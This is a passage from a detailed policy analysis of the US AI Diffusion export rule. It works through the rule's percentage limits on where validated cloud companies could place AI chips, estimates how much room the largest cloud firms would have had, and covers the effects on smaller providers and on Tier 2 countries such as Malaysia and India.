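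That $3.3 billion would have been a cost of the rule only if the company had no other reason to buy the chips. A company that already planned to add 150,000 H100s in the United States that year could have added 10,000 in Malaysia without changing its plans, provided it added the ones in the United States first. The limits would have been expensive for a company whose demand was growing mainly in Tier 2, but perhaps hardly noticeable for one building faster at home.

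Moving chips between countries would not have raised a company's limits, because the size of its fleet would have stayed the same. Shipping an H100 from Virginia to Malaysia would only have increased the company's share in Malaysia. Moving chips from Malaysia to Poland would have freed room under the 7 percent limit for Malaysia but left the company's Tier 2 total unchanged.

### Retiring chips at home

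A percentage limit can also tighten when a company does nothing abroad. Suppose the company with a million H100 equivalents is exactly at all its limits, with 500,000 in the United States, 250,000 in the allies and 250,000 in Tier 2, including 70,000 in Malaysia. It then scraps about 317,000 old A100s in the United States, which together count as 100,000 H100s. Its fleet falls to 900,000, and the shares change:

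| Location | Before | After | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44.4% | At least 50% |
| All of Tier 2 | 25% | 27.8% | At most 25% |
| Malaysia | 7% | 7.8% | At most 7% |

The company is now outside all three limits without having sent any more chips abroad. It could fix this by buying 100,000 H100 equivalents for its American sites or by moving 50,000 to the United States from other countries, at least half of them from Tier 2.

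Whether this would have been a violation depends on how to read "cannot transfer or install". A company that scraps chips in Ohio has not transferred or installed anything in Malaysia. On a literal reading, it would have broken no rule until it next sent chips abroad, and the limits would only have stopped it from expanding there. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, instead describes a duty to "keep" at least 75 percent of controlled chips in Tier 1, which the company would have broken as soon as it scrapped the A100s.

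The second reading is probably right for the 50 percent limit. Paragraph 6 measures that share on fixed dates, which makes sense only if BIS meant to look at where the whole fleet was on those dates. The case is weaker for the other two limits, which have no such wording. A cautious company would have treated all three as continuing duties, especially since paragraph 11 of the supplement required it to tell BIS if "at any time" it had not met a requirement.

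Replacing old chips would usually have solved the problem. About 26,400 GB300s would have matched the TPP of the 317,000 A100s in much less space. Because stored chips counted as part of the fleet, the company could also have kept the A100s until the new chips arrived. The risk would have been greater for a company that sold a large American site, or that stopped growing while its older chips at home wore out.

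### When 7 percent was more than the fixed caps

The other routes to a Tier 2 site had fixed caps in TPP, regardless of company size, while the 7 percent limit grew with a company's fleet. It equaled the country allocation of about 50,000 H100 equivalents for a company with a fleet of about 714,000 (50,000 ÷ 0.07). A company with a larger fleet could have placed more computing power in Malaysia than BIS was prepared to license to all unvalidated buyers there over three years. The 7 percent limit exceeded the 2027 NVEU ceiling only for fleets of more than about 4.6 million H100 equivalents.

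| Fleet (H100 equivalents) | Maximum in Tier 2 | Maximum in one Tier 2 country |
|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 1,700 | 476 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| 714,000 | 179,000 | 50,000, the country allocation |
| 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 140,000 |
| 4,570,000 | 1,143,000 | 320,000, the NVEU ceiling for 2027 |

The company in the top row would have gained almost nothing from the status. Its entire allowance outside Tier 1 was about 1,700 H100 equivalents, and it could have bought that many every year under the exemption for small orders, without an application or a FedRAMP audit.

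The comparison with the country allocation is only approximate, because no company had a right to all of it. A company with a fleet of 300,000 could have put 21,000 in Malaysia as a UVEU. It might have obtained more through ordinary licenses if it had applied before rivals used up the allocation.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) estimates that 7 percent would likely have amounted to "hundreds of thousands of chips". To place 200,000 H100s in one country under that limit, a company would have needed a total fleet of nearly 2.9 million H100 equivalents. The estimate therefore applies only to a very large company, or to one that keeps mostly older and weaker chips abroad.

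New chips would have made these fleet sizes easier to reach. At Harithas's conversion rate, a company would have needed only about 188,000 GB300s for its 7 percent to match the country allocation, and about 1.2 million to match the 2027 NVEU ceiling. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, point out that one cluster of about 13,000 GB300s would have used up a country's allocation. A UVEU that upgraded its entire fleet, by contrast, would have raised its own limits.

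### Reports and measurement dates

Each UVEU holder was to calculate its own percentages. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to companies that file US export declarations, makes the holder responsible for staying within the geographic limits. Nvidia or a server maker could have shipped to a holder in Malaysia without knowing what share of the holder's chips was already there.

BIS would have checked the results through two sets of reports, with different dates and contents:

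| Source of the duty | Due dates | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 10 of Supplement No. 10 | 1 February and 1 August | Chips of the holder, its parents and its subsidiaries, including chips not yet installed and chips lost, broken, moved or sold |
| Section 748.15 | 15 January and 15 July | Inventory of items received under the authorization, with dates of receipt |

The January and July reports covered the half-years ending on 31 December and 30 June. They would not have been enough to calculate the percentages, because they left out chips that the company had obtained in other ways, including those it bought for its American sites. BIS needed the February and August reports to determine the size of the fleet. Companies that shipped chips to holders from one foreign country to another would also have sent BIS half-yearly reports, and BIS could have compared those quantities with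 the ones the holders reported.

Paragraph 6 applies the 50 percent limit "on the reporting dates outlined in Section 10". The supplement has no Section 10, so this must mean the two dates in paragraph 10. An American company could therefore have had 52 percent of its fleet abroad in April, as long as it was back to 50 percent by 1 August. The sentence on the 25 and 7 percent limits doesn't mention reporting dates, so as worded, those limits applied all year.

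Whether the reporting dates governed all three limits or only the 50 percent limit could have decided whether a company was in breach. Suppose an American company has 1 million H100 equivalents, 240,000 of them in Tier 2. In March it ships 20,000 more to Brazil, and in June it adds 80,000 in the United States. Its Tier 2 share is 260,000 ÷ 1,020,000, or 25.5 percent, after the March shipment, and 260,000 ÷ 1,100,000, or 23.6 percent, on the 1 August reporting date. If the reporting dates governed all three limits, the company complied. If they governed only the 50 percent limit, it broke the 25 percent limit in March, which it could have avoided by installing the American chips first.

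The grammar and the duty in paragraph 11 to report any failure "at any time" favor the stricter reading. But BIS would have received a full count of the fleet only twice a year, and it had no obvious reason to measure one share at intervals and the other two continuously. It may have put the phrase in the wrong place. A company close to 25 percent would have been wise to ask BIS before shipping.

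Paragraph 10 requires a "complete facility-specific" account of the company's chips, but its detailed list of installed chips excludes Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and "countries not listed" in Tier 1, which leaves only Tier 1. Under the literal wording, a holder would have itemized its data centers in Virginia and Ireland but left out those in Malaysia and the Emirates, the sites BIS was worried about. The word "not" is probably a mistake, since without it the list would cover exactly the Tier 2 sites.

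Even with the mistake, BIS could have calculated most of what it needed. The second part of paragraph 10 required a breakdown of the holder's computing power everywhere outside Tier 3, so BIS could have subtracted the itemized Tier 1 sites to find the Tier 2 total. The 7 percent limit required a figure for each Tier 2 country, but the paragraph does not say whether the breakdown had to be by country.

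## What room the largest cloud companies would have had

BIS would have learned the size of each company's fleet from the half-yearly reports. Outsiders have to rely on estimates, and the most detailed come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing power. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google owned about 1.36 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later. At the start of 2025, Google could have put about 95,000 in Malaysia under the 7 percent limit. Oracle, with perhaps 300,000, could have put about 21,000 there.

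### Estimating the five fleets

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing the reported revenue of vendors such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's chips) by estimated chip prices. It then splits the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. Each company gets a middle estimate and a 90 percent range. For Google at the end of 2024, the range is 1.09 to 1.71 million. The estimate for Meta is 829,000, with a range of 658,000 to 1.05 million. About 603,000 of those were Nvidia chips, close to the 600,000 H100 equivalents that Meta had said it was aiming for.

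Shares of Nvidia's 2024 data center revenue give rough figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle on the same date. Epoch AI puts those shares at about 21, 8 and 5 percent. Google's share was also about 8 percent, and it owned about 433,000 H100 equivalents in Nvidia chips. Scaling from Google's figure gives Microsoft about 1.14 million, Amazon 433,000 and Oracle 270,000. The same method gives Meta 595,000, very near Epoch's own figure, so it seems sound enough. Microsoft and Oracle also bought AMD chips, which add perhaps 130,000 and 45,000. Oracle probably had a smaller share of Nvidia's sales before 2024, so I round its total down to 300,000. All three companies' figures could easily be off by a third.

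Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's totals for the end of 2025 as just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents for Microsoft and just over 1 million for Oracle. Amazon's total can be estimated in two ways. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. Subtracting the other four companies' totals from the five companies' share leaves about 2.4 million for Amazon. Adding Amazon's Nvidia chips (about as many as Google's 1.23 million) to its 1.4 million self-designed Trainium2 chips gives about 2.15 million H100 equivalents. The table below uses 2.3 million.

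### The limits in H100 equivalents

At the end of 2024, the limits would have been roughly these:

| Company | Fleet | Most outside Tier 1 (25%) | Most in one Tier 2 country (7%) | Least in the United States (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,360,000 | 340,000 | 95,000 | 680,000 |
| Microsoft | 1,300,000 | 325,000 | 91,000 | 650,000 |
| Meta | 829,000 | 207,000 | 58,000 | 415,000 |
| Amazon | At least 430,000 | 108,000 | 30,000 | 215,000 |
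| Oracle | 300,000 | 75,000 | 21,000 | 150,000 |

A year later they would have been about three times as high, and more for Amazon:

| Company | Fleet | Most outside Tier 1 (25%) | Most in one Tier 2 country (7%) | Least in the United States (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,980,000 | 1,245,000 | 349,000 | 2,490,000 |
| Microsoft | 3,500,000 | 875,000 | 245,000 | 1,750,000 |
| Meta | 2,310,000 | 578,000 | 162,000 | 1,155,000 |
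| Amazon | 2,300,000 | 575,000 | 161,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Oracle | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 | 500,000 |

The errors in the fleet estimates also make the limits uncertain. Google's 7 percent limit could have been between 76,000 and 120,000 at the start of 2025, and between 298,000 and 410,000 at the end. The companies' relative positions are more certain than the amounts, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would raise or lower every fleet estimate together.

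Epoch also counts chips once a vendor books the sale, so its totals include some that were still with a server maker or in transit. It estimates that only about 960,000 of Google's 1.36 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2024. Google's fleet would have included chips in its own warehouses but not those a server maker still owned. If only running chips had counted, Google's limit for one country would have been about 67,000 H100 equivalents.

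The second table shows fleets that grew while BIS was not enforcing the rule. If BIS had enforced it, a company might have bought fewer chips for Tier 2 countries or more for the United States.

### Which of Google's and Amazon's own chips counted

For chips below the main threshold of 4,800 TPP but above 1,600, the test was density: they counted if they had at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter of silicon. The companies' published speeds give these results:

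| Chip | TPP, approximately | Counted toward the fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | Yes, on density, since its die is under 600 square millimeters |
| Google TPU v5e | 3,150 | Yes, if its die is under about 530 square millimeters |
| Google TPU v5p | 7,300 | Yes |
| Google Trillium (TPU v6e) | 14,700 | Yes |
| Google TPU v7 | 37,000 | Yes |
| Amazon Inferentia, first version | 1,000 | No |
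| Amazon Trainium, first version, and Inferentia2 | 3,000 | Yes, if the die is under about 510 square millimeters |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,400 | Yes |

The v5e is a small, low-cost chip, so it probably counted. It is less clear whether the first Trainium and Inferentia2 did, but they matter little because Trainium2 is much faster.

Google gained the most from these chips. At the end of 2024, its TPUs were equivalent to about 916,000 H100s, two-thirds of its fleet. Without them, its limit for any one Tier 2 country would have been about 30,000 H100 equivalents instead of 95,000. By the end of 2025, its TPUs were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

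Google could also have benefited from its TPUs while keeping them in the United States, by using its foreign allowance for Nvidia chips, which cloud customers generally prefer. At the start of 2025, it could have placed 340,000 H100 equivalents outside Tier 1 under the 25 percent limit, equal to more than three-quarters of its Nvidia chips.

Amazon's limit in each country would have risen later, by 64,000 H100 equivalents by early 2026, because its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips have about as much computing power as 920,000 H100s. Half of those chips were on an Indiana campus that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. Amazon owned the chips and Anthropic only rented them, so the campus alone would have let Amazon put about 33,000 more H100 equivalents in Malaysia.

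Microsoft and Meta have also designed AI chips, but Epoch AI leaves these chips out because the two companies make far fewer of them. The two companies' true limits may therefore have been slightly higher than the tables show.

### Chips rented from other owners

Renting chips rather than owning them would have reduced Microsoft's limits more than those of the other four companies. CoreWeave had about 250,000 chips at the end of 2024, and one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, supplied 72 percent of its revenue in 2025. If Microsoft was renting the same share of the chips, it was renting about 180,000. Owning them would have raised its limit by 12,600 chips in each Tier 2 country and by 45,000 across Tier 2.

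Epoch AI notes that Microsoft has also rented from Oracle. Those chips, like the ones Oracle rents to OpenAI, would have added to Oracle's fleet. Meta began renting on a large scale only in late 2025, when it probably had fewer than 280,000 H100 equivalents from outside suppliers and may have had none.

A cloud company's limit can depend on whether it rents chips to a customer or the customer buys them directly. Anthropic used to rent TPUs from Google, but it has ordered about 600,000 v7 TPUs for 2026 directly from Broadcom. Together they have about as much computing power as 1.4 million H100s. If Google had bought them and rented them to Anthropic, Google's limit in each Tier 2 country would have risen by the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100s.

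Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally rather than by legal title. For example, outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center. Paragraph 6 did not define ownership, so BIS and Meta could have disagreed about how many of Hyperion's chips belonged to Meta's fleet.

### Where the companies were building in January 2025

The limits would have constrained only companies that wanted to put a large share of their chips in Tier 2, and most did not. Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centers for SemiAnalysis, found that most existing and planned AI capacity was in Tier 1, mainly in the United States. More than ten American campuses of about a gigawatt each were due to grow over the following two years. Sites abroad mostly ran trained models or did small and medium-sized training jobs.

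Each American campus would also have allowed its owner to install more computing power abroad. Epoch's figures for a large Texas site work out to about 864 H100 equivalents per megawatt of server power. At that density, a campus with a gigawatt of server power would hold about 864,000 H100 equivalents, enough to raise its owner's limit in each Tier 2 country by about 60,000.

Data center capacity was growing in Tier 2 countries too. Patel and colleagues expected AI chips to account for more than 5 gigawatts of it by 2027. In Brazil, the developer Scala Data Centers was proposing a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" beside an electrical substation, but it still needed a tenant with enough money to fill the site. Malaysia had about 3 gigawatts under construction, as much as Meta was using worldwide to serve its traffic in early 2024.

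Three gigawatts could power about 2 million H100s. The five companies' limits in Malaysia totaled about 295,000 at the start of 2025 and just under a million at the end. Even if all five had reached their limits, they would have left at least half of the three gigawatts for others.

All four of the large cloud companies had announced spending in Malaysia during 2024. The table shows how many H100s each sum could have bought at $25,000 each, the price that Harithas uses, if the company had spent every dollar on them:

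| Company | Announced spending | H100s it could have bought | 7 percent limit, end of 2024 | 7 percent limit, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $2.2 billion over four years | 88,000 | 91,000 | 245,000 |
| Google | $2 billion | 80,000 | 95,000 | 349,000 |
| Amazon | $6.2 billion through 2038 | 248,000 | At least 30,000 | 161,000 |
| Oracle | More than $6.5 billion | 260,000 | 21,000 | 70,000 |

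These are upper bounds, because the money also had to cover ordinary servers, networks and buildings. Microsoft and Google could not have broken the 7 percent limit with the sums they had announced. Amazon could have reached its limit for the end of 2024 with perhaps $750 million of AI chips, about an eighth of its budget, and its limit for the end of 2025 with about $4 billion, but it planned to spend that budget over 14 years. Oracle would have needed less than a tenth of its budget to reach its limit for the end of 2024 and about a quarter to reach its limit for the end of 2025.

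### Which limit each company would have reached first

Patel and colleagues' model projected that every major American hyperscaler would keep well over 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and comfortably over 75 percent in Tier 1 countries for the next few years. If that is right, the 7 percent limit was the only one likely to constrain any of them soon. Epoch's data cannot confirm the projection because they do not show where each company keeps its chips.

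Microsoft would probably have come closest to the limit in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues wrote that its planned investments there would bring it "right up against the line", so it could not take over the capacity that smaller companies would have to give up. The $2.2 billion it had announced would have brought it that close only if it had spent nearly all of the money on chips at once and its fleet had not otherwise grown. But SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, counts data centers, and Microsoft may have planned to lease or fill more of them than it had announced.

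Microsoft may also have been closer to the 50 percent limit than the others. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in January 2025 that the company would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year, more than half of it in the United States. That share could be 51 percent or 80 percent, and spending on buildings and chips is a poor guide to TPP, so his statement doesn't establish how close Microsoft was to the limit.

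Google had more room than Microsoft at both dates, and nothing in Patel and colleagues' account suggests it was near a limit. The first limit it reached would probably have been the 7 percent cap for a single Tier 2 country, but the public data do not show which country that would have been.

Amazon is the hardest to judge. Its fleet at the start of 2025 is uncertain because Trainium2 production was just beginning. A limit of 30,000 H100s per country would have been fairly tight for the world's largest cloud company. But Amazon spreads its data centers over many countries, so the 7 percent limit would have constrained it less, and it could in principle have reached the 25 percent limit first.

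Meta had the least reason to worry. It has no cloud business, so no customers were asking it for servers in their own countries. Its data centers outside the United States were mainly in Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Singapore, and only Singapore is in Tier 2. Meta could have put 58,000 H100 equivalents there at the start of 2025, more than half the size of the 100,000-chip cluster it had built to train its most advanced models.

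### Oracle in Malaysia

Oracle announced in October 2024 that it would spend more than $6.5 billion on a cloud region (a group of data centers) in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues judged that Oracle was "way over the limitations" and stood to lose the most from the rule.

Suppose Oracle had 300,000 H100 equivalents at the start of 2025 and none in Malaysia. It could have added about 22,600 there before they made up 7 percent of the enlarged fleet. At $25,000 each, they would have cost about $565 million, less than a tenth of the sum Oracle announced. Oracle has said that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment, because it leases its buildings, so it would very likely have spent more than $565 million on AI chips and passed the 7 percent limit.

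If Oracle had spent half the money on H100s, it would have bought 130,000. Added to a fleet of 300,000, they would have made up 30 percent of the total, so Malaysia alone would have put Oracle over the 25 percent limit for all of Tier 2. To keep those 130,000 within 7 percent of its total, Oracle would have needed a fleet of about 1.86 million.

Oracle's customers help explain why so much of its growth was abroad. They include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese customers from data centers outside China. Under the rule, it could have kept renting chips to ByteDance for running finished models, but not for training a model that the rule controlled.

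Oracle's limit in Malaysia would have risen considerably as its fleet grew. Between November 2023 and January 2025 it leased over 2 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States, more than any other company. If that figure refers to server power, the sites could hold about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Filling them would have brought Oracle's fleet to around 2 million and its limit in Malaysia to about 140,000. By September 2025 it had installed some 250,000 at a site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI. As long as Oracle built in Texas first, the rule would have delayed the Malaysian project more than prevented it, though a customer who wanted the chips in Malaysia in 2025 might not have waited.

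Oracle could also have given up UVEU status and applied to become an NVEU in Malaysia. The limit there was 120,000 H100 equivalents in early 2026 and 320,000 in 2027, more than the whole $6.5 billion could have bought. Patel and colleagues do not discuss this option for Oracle, but they thought BIS would probably want an agreement with the Malaysian government first. Having ByteDance as a customer could also have hurt Oracle's application.

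They argue more broadly that the rule was written to favor Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and call it "regulatory capture" by those companies. They were thinking mostly of foreign and small cloud companies, but the percentages similarly disadvantaged Oracle. In early 2025, Google or Microsoft could have supplied a customer who wanted 50,000 H100s in Malaysia, while Oracle could have supplied fewer than half that number. Amazon's advantage over Oracle was much smaller then, perhaps 30,000 against 21,000, and grew only as Amazon installed Trainium2.

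The rule favored large companies, but they did not necessarily ask for it. A limit set as a share of a company's fleet always gives more room to the companies with the most chips at home, and BIS had its own reasons for wanting chips in the United States. Microsoft, which was thought to benefit from the rule, was lobbying against the Tier 2 limits within weeks.

### What the companies said about the limits

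Oracle objected first and most strongly. In early January 2025, before BIS published the rule, executive vice president Ken Glueck wrote on the company's blog that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. He claimed it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent and hand that market to China.

The 80 percent figure is very hard to reconcile with the fleets in the tables. The five companies owned most of the world's AI computing power, mainly in places where the rule let them buy freely. By the end of 2025 they could also have placed about 3.5 million H100 equivalents outside Tier 1, equal to roughly half of the world's AI computing power a year earlier. Patel and colleagues, who disliked the rule, thought it might not reduce total chip shipments much. Glueck's warning makes more sense as a description of Oracle's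 own position.

When the rule came out, Smith said Microsoft was confident that it could comply with the security standards and still serve customers worldwide. But in late February he urged the Trump administration to keep those standards and drop the quantitative limits on Tier 2. He complained that the rule put friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel in that tier, and warned that they would turn to other suppliers, including China.

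At the start of 2025, Microsoft could have put about 91,000 H100 equivalents in each of Poland and Switzerland, nearly twice each country's allocation for all unvalidated buyers combined. It probably would not have wanted that many in Switzerland, so the percentage limits on Microsoft were not the problem there. Smith's point about customers is stronger, because a Swiss bank deciding where to run its AI systems for the next ten years might have worried about Switzerland being in the second tier, even if Microsoft had plenty of room under the limit.

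Amazon and Meta left more of the public argument to their trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, which also represents Microsoft. It warned in January 2025 that the rule would arbitrarily constrain American companies' sales abroad and could hand the market to foreign competitors. Meta, at least, had only a remote concern with the percentage limits. Amazon had more at stake because its limit in each country was low at the start of 2025 and would have depended on how quickly it could install its own chips in the United States.

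## Effects on smaller cloud companies, allied companies and host countries

The percentage limits were the same for every company, but they would have been much harder on small ones, because the number of chips a customer needs in one place does not depend on the supplier's size. To install 10,000 H100s for a customer in Malaysia under the 7 percent limit, a company would have needed a total fleet of about 143,000.

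Many compliance costs are also the same for small and large sites. A data center needed the same guards and yearly security audit whether it held 3,500 chips or 95,000. If those measures cost $5 million a year, that would be about $1,430 per chip at the smaller site and $53 at the larger one.

| H100 equivalents wanted in one Tier 2 country | Fleet needed under UVEU | Share of the country allocation, if licensed |
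|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 24,300 | 3% |
| 3,500 | 50,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 143,000 | 20% |
| 25,000 | 357,000 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 714,000 | 100% |

A company with a fleet of fewer than about 24,300 chips could have brought more chips into a single country in one year under the small-order exemption than UVEU status would have let it have there in total at that fleet size.

### A specialist cloud with 50,000 H100 equivalents

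Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. An American neocloud with 50,000 H100 equivalents would have had to keep at least 25,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 12,500 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 3,500 in any one of them. At $25,000 each, 3,500 H100s cost about $88 million and need roughly 5 megawatts of power.

UVEU status would have suited this company if it wanted small sites in several countries, for example 3,500 chips each in Malaysia, India and Brazil and 2,000 in Poland. If it wanted only one site of 3,500 chips and could wait, the exemption would have been enough, since it allowed 5,100 chips over three years. But BIS did not allow sales through distributors under the exemption, which could have been a problem for a company too small to buy directly from a manufacturer.

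For a site of 10,000 chips, an ordinary license would have been better than UVEU status. To go from 3,500 to 10,000 chips in Malaysia under UVEU status, the company would have had to buy about 86,000 more for other countries, at a cost of about $2.2 billion. A license for all 10,000 would have required no chips elsewhere and used a fifth of Malaysia's allocation. NVEU status would have been the better choice for a site that was going to keep growing, because the NVEU ceiling did not depend on how many chips the company had in total.

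Patel and colleagues expected most of the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave and the Dutch company Nebius, to be unaffected, because they would keep expanding in Tier 1 and get licenses for Tier 2. That seems plausible for CoreWeave, whose roughly 250,000 chips would have given it a limit of about 17,500 per country. A company a fifth its size would have relied much more on licenses.

### European and Japanese providers

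Allied companies had an advantage over American ones because they did not have to keep a minimum share of their computing power in their home country. A Japanese provider with 100,000 H100 equivalents could have kept 75,000 in Japan and spread the other 25,000 over four Southeast Asian countries. An American rival with the same total and 25,000 in Southeast Asia would have had to keep 50,000 in the United States, so it could have placed only 25,000 in Japan.

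European providers had the same freedom, but the rule split their home market between Tier 1 and Tier 2. A German company with 50,000 H100 equivalents could have put up to 3,500 in Poland and up to 12,500 across all 17 Tier 2 members of the European Union, minus any it had in Tier 2 countries elsewhere. The company might not have lost many customers, since it could have served Warsaw from Berlin. Poland would have lost more, because the building, the jobs and the tax revenue would have stayed in Germany.

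The security audit would probably have been harder for allied companies than for American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security required an assessor that the US government's FedRAMP program recognized and that had already certified a cloud provider at the FedRAMP High level. A provider that had never sold to the US government would have had no earlier FedRAMP work to build on.

Like the American neocloud, an allied company that wanted one large foreign site would have had to choose between a license and NVEU status.

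### A company whose first large site is in Tier 2

UVEU status would not have helped a new company that wanted to start with 10,000 H100s in Brazil, because the company would first have needed about 133,000 chips elsewhere.

A company building a data center in Brazil could have started much sooner with a license than with Verified End User status. BIS allowed the purchase order in a license application to depend on approval, so the company would not have had to commit its money first. Expanding later would have been harder because other buyers might have used up Brazil's allocation by then, a risk that a lender would have noticed.

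NVEU status would have left companies room to expand, and paragraph 1 of Supplement No. 10 allowed them to qualify with a "credible plan" to meet the security standards instead of a history of meeting them. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that newly emerging companies might find it extraordinarily difficult to take part. That follows from the arithmetic for UVEU status and a first site in Tier 2, but for NVEU status it is a guess about how BIS would have treated applicants.

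The company could also have rented chips in Brazil from a UVEU holder. This would have let it start operating immediately, but as a customer of a larger competitor.

### What could have reached a host country, and how soon

At the start of 2025, the five largest American owners of AI chips could together have put about 295,000 H100 equivalents in India, nearly six times the country's allocation, without using any of that allocation.

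Large foreign sites would probably also have opened sooner than large domestic ones. A new UVEU could have received its first chips about seven months after applying, while an Indian company that wanted more chips than the allocation allowed would have needed NVEU approval, which had no target date. Among small projects, domestic sites could have opened first, because an Indian company with a license for 5,000 chips would not have had to wait out the notice period for new UVEU sites.

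Harithas argues that the difference in approval times would have put pressure on the owners of new data centers, who borrow heavily and need paying tenants soon after construction. An owner waiting for NVEU approval would have had loan payments and no income, and Harithas expected many to lease their halls to hyperscalers instead. The rule did make approval faster for hyperscalers, but nobody can know how many owners would have given up on running their own chips.

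Under that arrangement, a Malaysian landlord would still have earned rent and the chips would have been in Malaysia, but an American company would have owned and run them. Supplement No. 10 did not require a UVEU to reserve any capacity for local customers, so a data center in Malaysia could have served only users in other countries.

### Secure access or dependence on American companies

The Biden administration presented the rule as a way to spread AI safely. BIS argued that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted companies outside the United States could obtain chips or models in large quantities, and that these companies might find uses American companies would miss. A bank in Jakarta, for example, could have rented time on a UVEU's chips in Indonesia instead of buying hardware, under security standards that few local operators could match.

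The administration also wanted that computing to be American. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails." Rhodium Group inferred that one aim was to make other countries dependent on US infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. According to Harithas, this dependence would have formed because changing providers is expensive once a customer has moved its data, trained its staff and built its software around one of them.

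These accounts agree on most of the facts, including that the bank in Jakarta would have had secure computing and would have found it hard to leave its supplier. They differ on how much this should worry a country, which depends partly on how much it trusts Washington. The bank could have lost its supplier if either government had withdrawn from an arrangement between the two.

UVEU status would have added mainly to dependence on American cloud companies, which is separate from dependence on American chips. India depends on American chips even without the rule. Nvidia supplies most of the computing hardware for the Indian government's AI program, according to Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026).

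### The reply that countries had their own route

Defenders of the rule could point out that domestic companies did not have to rent from American companies. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, call NVEU status the cornerstone of chip buying for Indian companies. A single Indian company with that status could have had about 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2027, more than three times the 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster. The Indian government's program aimed for 10,000 to 18,000 chips, which would have fit within the ordinary allocation if they were H100s.

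BIS also allowed several NVEUs in one country. Each had its own ceiling and did not count against the country's allocation, so India as a whole had no fixed maximum. The Indian government could have doubled its allocation by giving Washington security assurances, and a company could have prompted talks by naming in its license application the Indian officials BIS should contact.

This reply is strong on quantity but weaker on how soon and how reliably a domestic company could have got its chips. Harithas writes that NVEU applicants from Tier 2 were "strongly encouraged" to obtain an assurance from their government first. Paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10 goes further and requires an arrangement between their government and the US government for them to be eligible, but it sets no such condition for companies headquartered in Tier 1. Read literally, the paragraph would have let an American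 neocloud, but not an Indian company, become an NVEU in India without any agreement between Washington and New Delhi.

Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that BIS would approve any NVEU without assurances between the governments. They also warned that the NVEU route would tie Indian companies to American technology and that its security standards could strain smaller Indian operators. Rhodium Group's two examples of likely NVEUs, G42 in the Emirates and Singtel in Singapore, are large, well-connected companies that would have met these requirements more easily than a small Indian data center operator.

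Rhodium Group notes that the rule gave Tier 2 countries no way to move into Tier 1, so even a government that met every American request would have remained in Tier 2.

### What governments said about Tier 2

The European Commission objected on the day the rule took effect. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said it was in America's interest for the EU to buy advanced AI chips without limits. It called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk."

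The Baltic foreign ministers warned that the rule would create artificial divisions in the EU's single market and harm their national AI industries (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*). UVEU status would not have resolved either concern. It would have let Microsoft build a data center in Vilnius, but a Lithuanian company would still have had worse access to chips than a Finnish one.

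*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, published by the state-backed Polish research institute PISM, predicted that the restrictions would hinder leading Tier 1 companies from building data centers in countries such as Poland. This was doubtful for Microsoft, which had a limit of about 91,000 H100 equivalents, but more realistic for smaller investors, such as the German company with a limit of 3,500.

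India planned to raise its concerns about the rule privately. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* reported that the technology ministry had shared them with the national security adviser's office and would use an existing US-Indian forum on emerging technology. When the US announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, it cited damage to relations with dozens of "second-tier" countries as one reason, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*.

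### Forecasts for particular countries

Indian analysts paid the most attention to the 7 percent limit. In *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) report on an April 2025 meeting of officials, companies and experts from both countries. They write that the predominant view in India was that the rule would limit how much American companies could build there. An executive at an American chip company cited the 7 percent limit as one reason India would soon exceed its cap of 50,000 chips. That cannot be right, because chips installed under UVEU status did not count toward the cap. The limit could still have restricted an American company that already had a large share of its chips in India.

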